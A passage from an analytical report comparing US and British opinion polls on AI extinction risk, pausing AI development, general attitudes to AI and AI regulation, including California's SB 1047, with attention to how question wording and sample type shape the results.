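| YouGov | April 2023 | Opt-in | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | Opt-in | Very or somewhat likely that AI will cause extinction | 44% |
| Elsey and Moss | April 2023 | Opt-in (Prolific), 2,444 | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
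| Elsey and Moss | April 2023 | Same people | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| Elsey and Moss | April 2023 | Same people | Most likely cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | Opt-in | AI could threaten the future of civilisation | 61% |
| Elsey and Moss | June 2023 | Opt-in (Prolific), 2,407 | Agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
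| Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | Online, 2,064 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | September 2026 | Opt-in | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Random telephone | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

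In the table, only the Monmouth and Quinnipiac polls used random samples, and both asked about worry or concern. The figures on how likely people consider extinction all come from online panels or from Jain's survey of voters.

### What people mean by "concerned"

Elsey and Moss point out that "concerned" can mean several things. A respondent may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully say they are very concerned.

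To separate these meanings, Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. They found that 72% worried a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, so even fewer people can have worried that much about extinction. The June survey gave almost the same result. Both surveys came before the AI news of the past three years, and the share of people who worry a lot may well be higher now.

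Quinnipiac's polls suggest that people use "concerned" loosely. In March 2026, 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). In September, 73% said the same about a threat to human survival. If people were weighing that particular danger, the figure should have been much lower, unless opinion had changed sharply since March. Quinnipiac also asked in September whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing harm on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Some of the 73% were therefore probably thinking of terrorists or hostile governments rather than an AI system that escapes control.

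The Argument's poll shows that believing AI will probably end humanity can have little effect on people's other answers. While 27% of voters said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, while a quarter thought it likely and left AI out. Jain's title says that this second group doesn't care, but voters could choose only two issues, and someone who expects extinction in a hundred years can reasonably choose the cost of living instead. Some may never have thought about the extinction question before. Others may have been bogus respondents, who can inflate estimates of rare beliefs far more than estimates of common ones.

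### Time limits and percentages

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a survey that asked the same people two versions of a question. In April 2023, 9% of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought it was within 50 years. Sampling cannot explain any of that difference. YouGov set no time limit and got 44%, but it also used a different panel and different answer options, so the missing time limit may explain only part of the gap.

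In June, Elsey and Moss instead asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. But half of the public would say 15% or more, and some very high answers raised the average to 26%. A journalist could accurately report that the typical American sees a 1%, 15% or 26% chance, depending on whether they used the most common answer, the median or the mean. Elsey and Moss recommend publishing the whole distribution, and caution that people who give a percentage may not fully understand what it implies.

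Percentages also show that the same belief can make a person look unworried in one poll and alarmed in another, depending on the wording of the answers. A survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019 by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, gave a range of probabilities for each verbal answer, such as 5% to 20% for "unlikely" and 60% to 80% for "somewhat likely". On that scale, the median answer of 15% for extinction by 2100 counts as "unlikely". Yet someone who believed there was a 15% chance of everyone dying could easily have told Public First that the risk was "significant".

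GovAI asked about harm rather than extinction. In its survey, 28% of respondents saw at least a 60% chance that AI would cause widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment within ten years. Asked how large the impact would be if such harm occurred, 15% said catastrophic and another 15% said they didn't know.

The Center for AI Safety's statement got majority support because people can agree with it without thinking extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance at 2% can still want governments to treat it as a priority, as they might with a pandemic. Elsey and Moss also asked whether people supported the statement, and 58% did, so the 59% who agreed with it was not simply a product of the agree/disagree format. They varied which version came first and whether the positive or negative answers were listed first.

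### AI on a list and AI unprompted

Naming AI in a question makes people more likely to think of it as a danger. To see who would mention it unprompted, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults on Prolific to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). A language model categorized the answers, and the researchers checked its work by hand. After weighting, 9% named AI, robots or something similar.

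YouGov asked the British public a similar question in 2023, but gave people a list of threats and let them choose up to three.

| Cause of extinction | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 | Written in by respondents, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

The difference for AI is larger than the 8 points suggest. Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average, so more people should have named most causes in 2024. The shares naming climate change, pandemics and cosmic events all rose by a quarter to a half. If AI's share had risen in proportion, 21% to 26% would have named it. The share naming nuclear weapons also fell, but many people wrote "war" without specifying a type, and 75% named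 war or weapons of mass destruction.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, had earlier asked Americans and Dutch people a similar open question. According to Elsey and Moss, 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. All three open-answer figures are several times lower than the shares of people who tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction from AI.

Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. Some people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Others may have thought of it but feared looking silly, and seeing it on a list may reassure them that the answer is respectable. The April 2023 survey allows a rough test of the second explanation, because it also asked people to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%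 and the median 13%, while 9% gave that answer themselves. Some people may have hidden their own view, or people may simply overestimate how many others are worried.

A prompted figure describes how people react when a pollster raises the subject. It is still valid, since people often have sincere opinions about things that weren't on their minds. But the unprompted figure is more relevant to a government that wants to know whether voters are already demanding action to prevent extinction.

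### Polls on pausing AI

Support for pausing AI development depends heavily on what else people can choose.

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Opt-in | Support or oppose a six-month pause | 69% support |
| YouGov, April 2023, three other wordings | Opt-in | Support or oppose a pause on some AI development | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Opt-in (Prolific) | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
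| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Online | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Random telephone | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Elsey and Moss attribute their lower figure to more neutral wording. They told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter and that others disagreed, while YouGov told people in one version that more than 1,000 had signed. But YouGov still found 60% in favour when one of its versions included a short statement of the opposing case, so the panel is a plausible alternative explanation. In the Sentience Institute's comparison, support for banning sentient AI was 9 points lower on Prolific than in the Ipsos sample, about the same as the gap between Elsey and Moss's figure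 and YouGov's.

Despite the headline numbers, support for a pause probably did not fall from 69% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, given that concern about AI rose over the same period. When Quinnipiac offered both slowing down and stopping, more people chose slowing down, and 77% chose one or the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Public First's poll did not offer slowing down, so people who wanted it had to choose between a pause and carrying on, or give no preference.

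### Opt-in and random samples compared

Only two pairs of polls in the extinction table asked an opt-in sample and a random sample similar questions at roughly the same time. In one pair, 55% of Monmouth's telephone sample in early 2023 were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and three months later 46% of YouGov's opt-in sample were concerned that AI could end the human race.

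In September 2026, 73% of Quinnipiac's telephone sample were concerned that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. If liberals, moderates and conservatives each made up a third of YouGov's sample, its total would have been 68% even if every moderate had been concerned. The real total was probably well below that.

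Both times, the random sample was more worried, the opposite of what one would expect if opt-in panels exaggerated fear of extinction. But the polls in each pair differed in more than their sampling. The telephone polls asked about something milder, since AI can "threaten" human survival without ending it. Online respondents can usually tick "not sure", whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents did not say whether they were concerned. People may also be reluctant to tell a live interviewer that the end of humanity doesn't concern them, because they want to seem thoughtful.

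A third pair of polls asked a broader question, whether AI would do more good or more harm, and differed much more. Monmouth found that 9% of adults expected more good and 41% more harm. On Prolific three months later, Elsey and Moss found 48% and 31%. They suggest that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" made people imagine something hostile, and that their own finer answer options drew people away from the neutral answer. Both explanations are plausible, but Prolific members also like AI much more than the public does, as the comparison between Konya and colleagues' sample and Pew's showed. The two polls still differed by 15 points on whether to regulate AI as the government regulates medicines, even though the wording was nearly identical.

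### Do web-savvy panelists skew the results?

One objection to the opt-in figures is that people who join online panels are unusually comfortable with the internet. If such people understand AI better and therefore fear it more, online polls will exaggerate the fear of extinction. Supporters of this argument can cite Sturgis and Kuha (2022), who found that YouGov's estimate of problem gambling in Britain was far higher than estimates from random samples, especially those interviewed in person. The likely reason is that online gambling is more addictive and people at risk of addiction prefer it, so a panel of keen internet users includes too many problem gamblers.

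Leaving out people who are offline can't by itself cause a large error in polls about AI. About 7% of American adults said in 2021 that they never used the internet. If 46% of everyone else were concerned about extinction and none of the offline people were, the true figure would be 43%, so an online poll would be only 3 points too high. A larger error would have to come from differences between internet users who join panels and those who don't. The gambling example probably involves such differences too, and some gamblers may also have been too embarrassed to tell an interviewer in person.

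Elsey and Moss tested part of the objection in their June survey by weighting respondents according to how often they used the internet. This changed the results little, if at all. The weighting could not show how people who never go online would have answered.

Pew found that frequent users of AI worry about it less, so on general attitudes the skew seems to be in the opposite direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the same pattern among 1,320 members of a probability-based panel in June and July 2026. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users.

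Fear of extinction could still follow a different pattern from general pessimism. In April 2023, younger people were more likely to think it at all possible that AI could cause extinction, but in June people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree that preventing it should be a global priority. A sample with too many young people would have overstated belief in the risk and understated support for acting on it. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, so a sample with too many liberals would still have been about right. By 2026 the gap was 17 points, so political balance now matters too. Weighting by past vote, as many pollsters do, should remove most of the error from a politically unbalanced sample.

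Polls of random samples also find widespread concern. Besides Quinnipiac's 73%, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in October 2026 found that 8 in 10 Americans want AI kept under human control, according to Fortune. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) shows that these polls draw respondents from NORC's randomly recruited AmeriSpeak panel and weight them by age, education and 2024 vote, among other traits. This is strong evidence that broad unease about AI isn't an artefact of opt-in panels. It doesn't confirm any figure for how many people expect extinction, because someone can want AI kept under human control and still think it will never kill anyone.

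Question wording accounts for more of the spread in the extinction table than sample type does. In one group of Prolific members, between 4% and 22% could be counted as believing in AI extinction, depending on the question. A single set of answers in Public First's poll could support a headline figure of 17%, 37% or 63%. Random and opt-in samples differed on concern by 9 points in 2023 and perhaps 20 in 2026, and part of each gap came from wording. Sample type could still move a figure by 10 points or more, in a direction that is hard to predict. Its effect on the likelihood questions is unknown, because none of these pollsters put one to a random sample.

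## Two 2025 polls that seemed to disagree about AI

Differences in wording explain more of the disagreement between extinction polls than differences in sampling do, and the same is true of two widely quoted polls on AI in general. Ipsos (2025) reported that 42% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 41% did not. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. The samples also differed, since Pew's was random and Ipsos's was online.

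### What each poll asked

In a 30-country survey that ran from March 21 to April 4, 2025, Ipsos asked about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 74 whether they agreed or disagreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Seventeen percent took neither side. Ipsos weighted the results to the census and gave a credibility interval of 3.5 points.

Pew questioned 5,023 members of its randomly recruited panel from June 9 to 15. It asked how they felt about AI's growing role in daily life and offered three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew rotated the order of the first two answers and always put "equally" last; 38% chose "equally." Pew offered no "not sure" option, and 1% gave no answer.

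The two series have also moved in opposite directions. In Ipsos's US samples, agreement with the statement rose from 37% in 2023 to 42% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual review of AI data, treats agreement as "optimism" and reports that it rose 4 points in the US between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, the share of Pew's respondents who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 11%.

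### Feelings and judgements

The Ipsos survey contains a result much like Pew's. Among the same thousand Americans who were evenly split on benefits, 64% agreed that AI products made them nervous and 38% agreed, in a separate question, that the products made them excited.

Pew's format makes the contrast look starker because each person could give only one answer. Someone who is both nervous and excited counts towards both Ipsos figures but only towards Pew's "equally" group. Pew's 10% therefore covers only people who were more excited than concerned about AI, and leaves out the 38% who were as excited as they were concerned.

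Ipsos asked for a judgement instead of a feeling, but that may not explain why its result was more positive. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a research review for GovAI, stresses that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it. But when YouGov asked 1,128 members of its opt-in panel for both in August 2025, the answers nearly matched. 24% felt positive about AI and 38% felt negative, while 25% thought the benefits for society outweighed the drawbacks, 36% thought the reverse, 20% called them about equal and 19% didn't know.

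Pew's June survey also asked for a judgement, having people rate AI's benefits and its risks for society separately. 25% rated the benefits high or very high. Pew did not publish how many rated the benefits above the risks, but the share cannot exceed 30%, because anyone who did so must have rated the benefits at least high (25%) or the risks low or very low (5%). That is well below Ipsos's 42%, though people who gave both the same rating might still have leaned one way if asked to choose.

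### Second Raven's repeat of the Ipsos question

The research firm Second Raven tried to explain the contrast in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* On October 30, 2025, it put Ipsos's statement to a census-matched sample of 500 US adults, of whom 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked the respondents what they had been picturing when they answered.

Most respondents (64%) had considered only AI's effects on individuals, such as finding information or saving time. Of these, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. Of these, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

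The gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance, but the reversal is less certain because only about 180 people had considered society. Even in a random sample of that size, chance could shift an 8-point lead by about 12 points either way.

The interviews also came after the answers, so people may have been justifying a view they already held. Someone who likes AI may cite an example from their own week, while someone who dislikes it may mention layoffs. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers, but its method can't show that. To do so, the firm would have needed to tell a random half of respondents to think about society before answering. The firm also has an interest in the result, since it recommends AI interviews like its own as part of the remedy.

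The same wording produced a 1-point lead for agreement in Ipsos's poll and a 30-point lead in Second Raven's. Differences in what people were picturing don't easily explain the gap. Second Raven's poll would have matched Ipsos's 41% disagreement only if nearly everyone in its sample had been thinking about society, and agreement would then have been about 31%, not the 42% Ipsos found.

Second Raven does not state its answer options. Since 30% of its respondents took neither side, it may have offered a middle answer that Ipsos did not. But a middle answer draws people away from both sides, so it can't have raised agreement from 42% to 50%. The seven months between the polls probably don't explain the difference either, because Ipsos's US figure had been rising by only 2 or 3 points a year. The most likely main cause is therefore the panel, which Second Raven does not name. Earlier questions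 could also have mattered. Ipsos's questionnaire covered disinformation and the job market, and if those questions came first, they would have made respondents think about society.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Pew Research Center (2026) asked its panel in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or language models (6%). Another 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a type, and fewer than one person in 200 named driverless cars. Some respondents therefore answer questions about "AI" with chatbots in mind, while others think of robots. In June 2025, Pew first showed respondents a description of AI as something that learns human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. It dropped that description in 2026.

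The contrast between personal and social effects appears even without interviews. In Ipsos's American sample, 33% of people with jobs expected AI to improve their own job in the next three to five years, and 16% expected it to make their job worse. Among the whole sample, 20% expected the job market to improve and 43% expected it to get worse.

Pew's 2026 survey found a smaller difference in a random sample. More people expected AI's impact on them personally over the next 20 years to be negative (31%) than positive (23%). For society, the gap was wider, at 40% negative and 16% positive. Everyone answered both questions, so the difference between the two questions can't come from optimists and pessimists picturing different things, as it might in Second Raven's data.

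### Agree/disagree questions

Ipsos's statement also invites acquiescence, whereas Pew's question doesn't ask people to agree with anything. Agreeing takes less effort than working out an objection, and Ipsos's statement gives only one side of the argument. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) cites more than five decades of research on this bias. It also examines the alternative of writing answers specific to the subject, as YouGov did by offering "benefits outweigh", "drawbacks outweigh" and "about equal". Because Ipsos's statement favours AI, acquiescence would make the public look keener on AI than it is.

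Researchers can measure yes-saying by randomly showing people either a statement or its denial. Hill and Roberts did this with a claim about the 2016 US election in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. Without yes-saying, the share who accept the claim should equal the share who reject the denial. In their online sample, the first share was about 15 points higher. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* reports two repeats from August 2025, which found a gap of 12 points among 2,193 people on the marketplace Hill and Roberts used and 5 points among 3,036 people on a better panel. How much an agree/disagree format distorts a result therefore depends partly on who is answering.

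If yes-saying inflates each version equally, each accounts for half of the gap. A 12-point gap would change Ipsos's 42% to 41% into 36% to 47%, while a 5-point gap would give 39.5% to 43.5%. Either correction would put drawbacks ahead. These are only illustrations, since false political claims may attract more yes-saying than a statement about AI products. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) also finds that the size of the bias varies across samples and topics, so there is no standard amount to subtract.

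British experiments by YouGov tested a balanced choice directly. YouGov randomly divided its respondents and asked about government help for Ukraine in three ways.

| Wording | Share saying the government does too little |
|---|---|
| Do you agree that it is not doing enough? | 22% |
| Do you agree or disagree that it is not doing enough? | 24% |
| Is it doing too little, too much or about the right amount? | 17% |

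Adding "or disagree" to the question did not lower the figure, but replacing the question format lowered it by 5 to 7 points. Some of that drop may have come from the new "right amount" answer, which gave mildly dissatisfied people another option.

Statements that include a reason distort answers more. When YouGov asked neutrally, 20% of Britons wanted to leave the European Convention on Human Rights. When the statement added that leaving would give the country better control of its borders, 38% agreed. YouGov expects such effects to be larger where opinions are weak. About a quarter of Britons typically don't know whether the country should leave the convention, compared with one in six on sending fighter jets to Ukraine. AI falls between the two, with 19% unsure about its benefits and drawbacks in YouGov's American survey.

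No published experiment seems to have compared an agree/disagree format with a balanced choice on a question about AI. The closest is Elsey and Moss's 2023 test of "agree" against "support", but both versions asked respondents to accept or reject a single position.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people had to form an opinion while reading Ipsos's statement. Only 44% of the American sample said they knew which types of products and services use AI, yet 83% gave an opinion on them, so at least 39% judged them without claiming to know which ones they were. Such answers can still reflect a real general impression, but they depend heavily on what the question brings to mind.

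Offering a "not sure" option reveals some of this uncertainty. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 15% chose it when asked about AI's benefits, 11% when asked about its risks, and 33% when asked whether they would ever trust AI with important decisions. The concern question had no such option, and some people without a view probably chose "equally concerned and excited". The 38% who gave that answer may therefore include people with hardly any feelings about AI as well as people with strong mixed feelings.

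Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer neutral or "not sure" answers. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), which omitted the neutral answer from a question about remote work, cites research by Krosnick and colleagues, who found that such options let people avoid thinking. But leaving them out forces people with no opinion to invent one. Offering "not sure" doesn't eliminate people's tendency to agree with statements, either. When the 2025 replications offered it to a random part of each sample, wording effects on the better panel were strongest among people who had that option.

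Dropping the "not sure" answers and recalculating the percentages also gives educated people more influence on the result. In Hill and Roberts's data, about 45% of people with a high school education or less chose "not sure", compared with 32% of those with postgraduate degrees. Educated people's use of AI and their opinions about it also differ from everyone else's.

### What a better sample would have changed

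The table puts the polls on a common footing by ignoring people who took neither side, which reduces the effect of different middle options.

| Poll | Sample | Question, shortened | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable, as a share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, spring 2025 | Online, about 1,000 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 42% | 41% | 51% |
| Second Raven, October 2025 | Panel not named, 500 | The same | 50% | 20% | 71% |
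| YouGov, August 2025 | Opt-in, 1,128 | Benefits or drawbacks for society | 25% | 36% | 41% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Random, 5,023 | More excited or more concerned | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Random, 5,119 | Impact on you personally | 23% | 31% | 43% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Random, 5,119 | Impact on society | 16% | 40% | 29% |

On Pew's panel, the last column runs from 17% to 43%, depending on the question. If Ipsos had put its statement to that panel, agreement would probably have fallen somewhat, because a random sample has fewer AI enthusiasts and fewer people who tend to agree with any statement. But agreement would almost certainly have stayed far above 10%, because the Ipsos statement is about whether products are useful on balance, while Pew's question is about which of two feelings is stronger. A better sample would therefore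 have narrowed the gap between Ipsos and Pew without closing it.

Ipsos and Second Raven used the same wording, so sampling matters more for the 20-point difference between them in the same column. Sampling may even reverse the answer to Pew's question, since Konya and colleagues' Prolific members were more often excited than concerned. A random sample would show which of these results to believe. Another random sample supports Pew's result, as Quinnipiac University (2026) also found more concern than excitement in March 2026.

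To measure the two effects separately, a pollster would have to ask a random sample and an opt-in sample both questions at the same time, and show half of each sample a reversed version of the Ipsos statement. Nobody seems to have done this for AI.

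## Polls on regulating AI

Groups that want an AI law passed or stopped pay for many of the polls about it, and whoever pays for a poll usually influences the questions. Wording therefore matters even more in these polls than in polls on how people feel about AI.

Several of the polls that reached policymakers in 2026 came from campaigners. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants strict rules against catastrophic risks, polled likely voters in June and published the questions in *AI Toplines* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, hired the firm Morning Consult to survey 750 Republican voters for ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026).

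For *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation polled people on proposed AI laws nationally and in 39 competitive states and congressional districts. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports the results of a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 adults in October. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) covers a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre. *Trump and AI* (2026), a single page of results from September, doesn't identify a sponsor, though its layout closely resembles the AI Policy Institute's.

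| Poll | Sample | Question, shortened | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October | Opt-in, about 1,000 voters | More or less regulation of AI | 66% | 12% |
| Harvard/Harris, autumn | Probably opt-in, voters | A bipartisan government agency to regulate AI | 74% | not reported |
| Program for Public Consultation, February | Opt-in, 2,509 adults | A new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules | 80% | not reported |
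| *Trump and AI*, September | Opt-in, 1,007 likely voters | Safety or innovation as the priority | 76% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Opt-in, 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary review of advanced models | 65% | 22% |
| ARI, May | Online, 750 Republican voters | Trump's plan for government testing before release | 76% | 12% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Random telephone, adults | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% | 9% |
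| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Probability-based, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little or too much to regulate AI | 68% | 8% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | Probability-based, 2,980 adults | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | not reported |

### What random and opt-in samples agree on

In every poll in the table, a large majority favored more oversight, however the pollster recruited the sample. The best comparison is between Navigator's opt-in sample and the two probability-based panels, because all three answered a general question about how much regulation there should be. Navigator's 66% is 2 points below Annenberg's 68%, while the two probability-based panels differ by 8 points, more than chance would usually produce. Opinion may have changed between July and October. Navigator recorded a 6-point rise since December 2025, but Annenberg's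 figure rose only 2.5 points between its spring and summer surveys, which was within the range of chance.

Navigator's sample would have the direction of opinion wrong only if about 27 percentage points of its respondents belonged on the other side, far more than the average error of 5.8 points in Pew's opt-in samples. Having too many AI users would not reverse the result either. On Annenberg's panel, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users said the government had done too little, so a sample with 30 points too many heavy users and 30 points too few non-users would understate the overall share by about 2 points.

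Majorities of both parties also wanted more regulation in all three polls, but the gap between the parties varied. It was 22 points on Annenberg's panel (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans), 18 in USC's survey and 13 in Navigator's. For Maryland's proposed agency it was only 6 points. Question wording is a more likely cause of this variation than bogus respondents. Annenberg and USC asked whether the government had done too little, and with a Republican president in office, Democrats had an extra reason to say yes. Bogus respondents can shrink the gap because their answers are unrelated to the party they claim, but if they made up 10% of each party's respondents, a true gap of 22 points would still measure about 20.

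ARI's poll shows the same effect. ARI told Republicans that President Trump was considering a plan to test advanced AI systems, and 76% supported the plan. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked about government testing without mentioning Trump and included an argument against testing, and 65% of Republicans were in favour.

The AI Policy Institute and *Trump and AI* also weighted respondents by whether they had passed attention checks. Neither explains how. If 20% of a sample failed and the pollster gave each of them half weight, they would still make up 11% of the weighted sample. Pew's 2020 study showed that most bogus respondents pass a simple check anyway, so this weighting is better than nothing but doesn't guarantee honest answers.

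### Opposed polls on a California bill

Polls on California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, are the clearest case of sponsors getting opposite answers. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and would have let the state's attorney general sue them in some cases of serious harm. According to The American Prospect, it applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model.

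The AI Policy Institute polled 1,000 Californians on July 9, 2024, for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The question described a law that would require developers of advanced AI to conduct safety tests and make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then gave supporters' arguments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' arguments about red tape, companies leaving the state and harm to small developers. Of the respondents, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

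A month later the firm Bold Decision polled 1,005 likely voters for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full question. Respondents read that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies may develop AI models, that small startups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that some people thought the bill would drive investment and jobs away. The question contained no argument in favour of the bill and did not mention safety. Just before it, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. Of those polled, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

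Wiener called this a push poll question and said it described "a made-up bill". The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill's text. The American Prospect's article is sympathetic to the bill, but its factual objection is strong, since few small startups spend $100 million on training a model. Strictly speaking, a push poll spreads a claim under the pretence of asking about it. The Chamber's poll was closer to a message test, which campaigns use to learn how people respond to an argument. Its results show how Californians reacted after reading only the opponents' case, so they can't be used to measure opinion of the bill itself.

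The AI Policy Institute's question was fairer but not neutral. Its summary of the bill used "catastrophic harm" and "appropriate precautions" and left out the new state body the bill would have created. When the institute asked about that body separately, support was 53%, compared with 74% for requiring safety measures.

Three more polls help to separate the effects of wording from those of sampling. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) is evidently the poll commissioned in May by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill. YouGov surveyed voters nationwide for the *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) of Economic Security Project Action, whose sister organisation also co-sponsored the bill. The AI Policy Institute wrote the questions for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* with Dean Ball, a researcher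 sceptical of AI regulation.

| Poll, 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely voters from the voter file, by phone, email and text | None | 77% | not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 Californians, web panels | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely voters, online | Against only | 28% | 46% |
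| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | 1,018 likely voters, web panels | Both sides | 62% | 25% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 voters nationwide, opt-in | None | 78% | 12% |

Binder and YouGov described the bill in almost the same words and got almost the same results, although Binder contacted Californians chosen from voter records and YouGov sampled the whole country from its opt-in panel. Support was 77% in Binder's poll and 78% in YouGov's, and strong support was 55% and 54%. The agreement could be partly luck, since the populations and dates differed too. The July and August polls both surveyed about 1,000 Californians online, a month apart, but their different questions reversed the result, with support figures 31 points apart.

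The question Binder and YouGov asked was also worded in the bill's favour. It described the requirements that companies test for risks such as attacks on the power grid and add "reasonable safeguards", but not any drawbacks. That may be why support was 15 to 20 points higher than in the polls that included arguments from both sides.

The jointly written poll is the best evidence of what Californians thought, because a critic of the bill helped word it. Supporters of the bill emphasize it, and Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, calls it an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study that opponents design together. The main question still had two weaknesses. The opponents' case concerned open-source AI and the concentration of power, which is harder to follow than an argument about lost jobs. It also came before the supporters' case, so the last thing respondents read was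 about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Support looked weaker in later questions. After reading longer arguments, 54% of respondents agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After reading which politicians, newspapers and experts were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. By then the supporters' lead had dropped from 37 points to 15.

### People who had no view

YouGov's second question was whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign or reject the bill, and 80% said he should sign. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 52% said so. The difference comes from the answer options, not the samples. YouGov offered only two answers, whereas the institute also offered "not sure", which 34% chose. Among the rest of the institute's respondents, 79% wanted Newsom to sign. The two polls therefore found similar support among people with an opinion, but YouGov's format hid that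 many people probably had none.

Although the institute's respondents had read a description of the bill minutes earlier, 38% weren't sure how their representatives should vote on it. Another 47% wanted a vote in favour, 12 points below the share who had said they supported the bill. People seem to find it easier to support a policy in a survey than to say how a legislator should vote on it.

### State or federal rules

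Congress has been debating who should regulate AI, and in 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would block states from regulating the development of AI models. Polls on the question seem to contradict each other.

| Poll | Choice offered | States | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, California, 2024 | Where AI policy is best addressed | 25% | 51% |
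| AI Policy Institute with Ball, California, 2024 | California should lead if Congress does nothing, or only Washington should regulate | 47% | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring 2026 | Who should take the lead | 15% | 52% |

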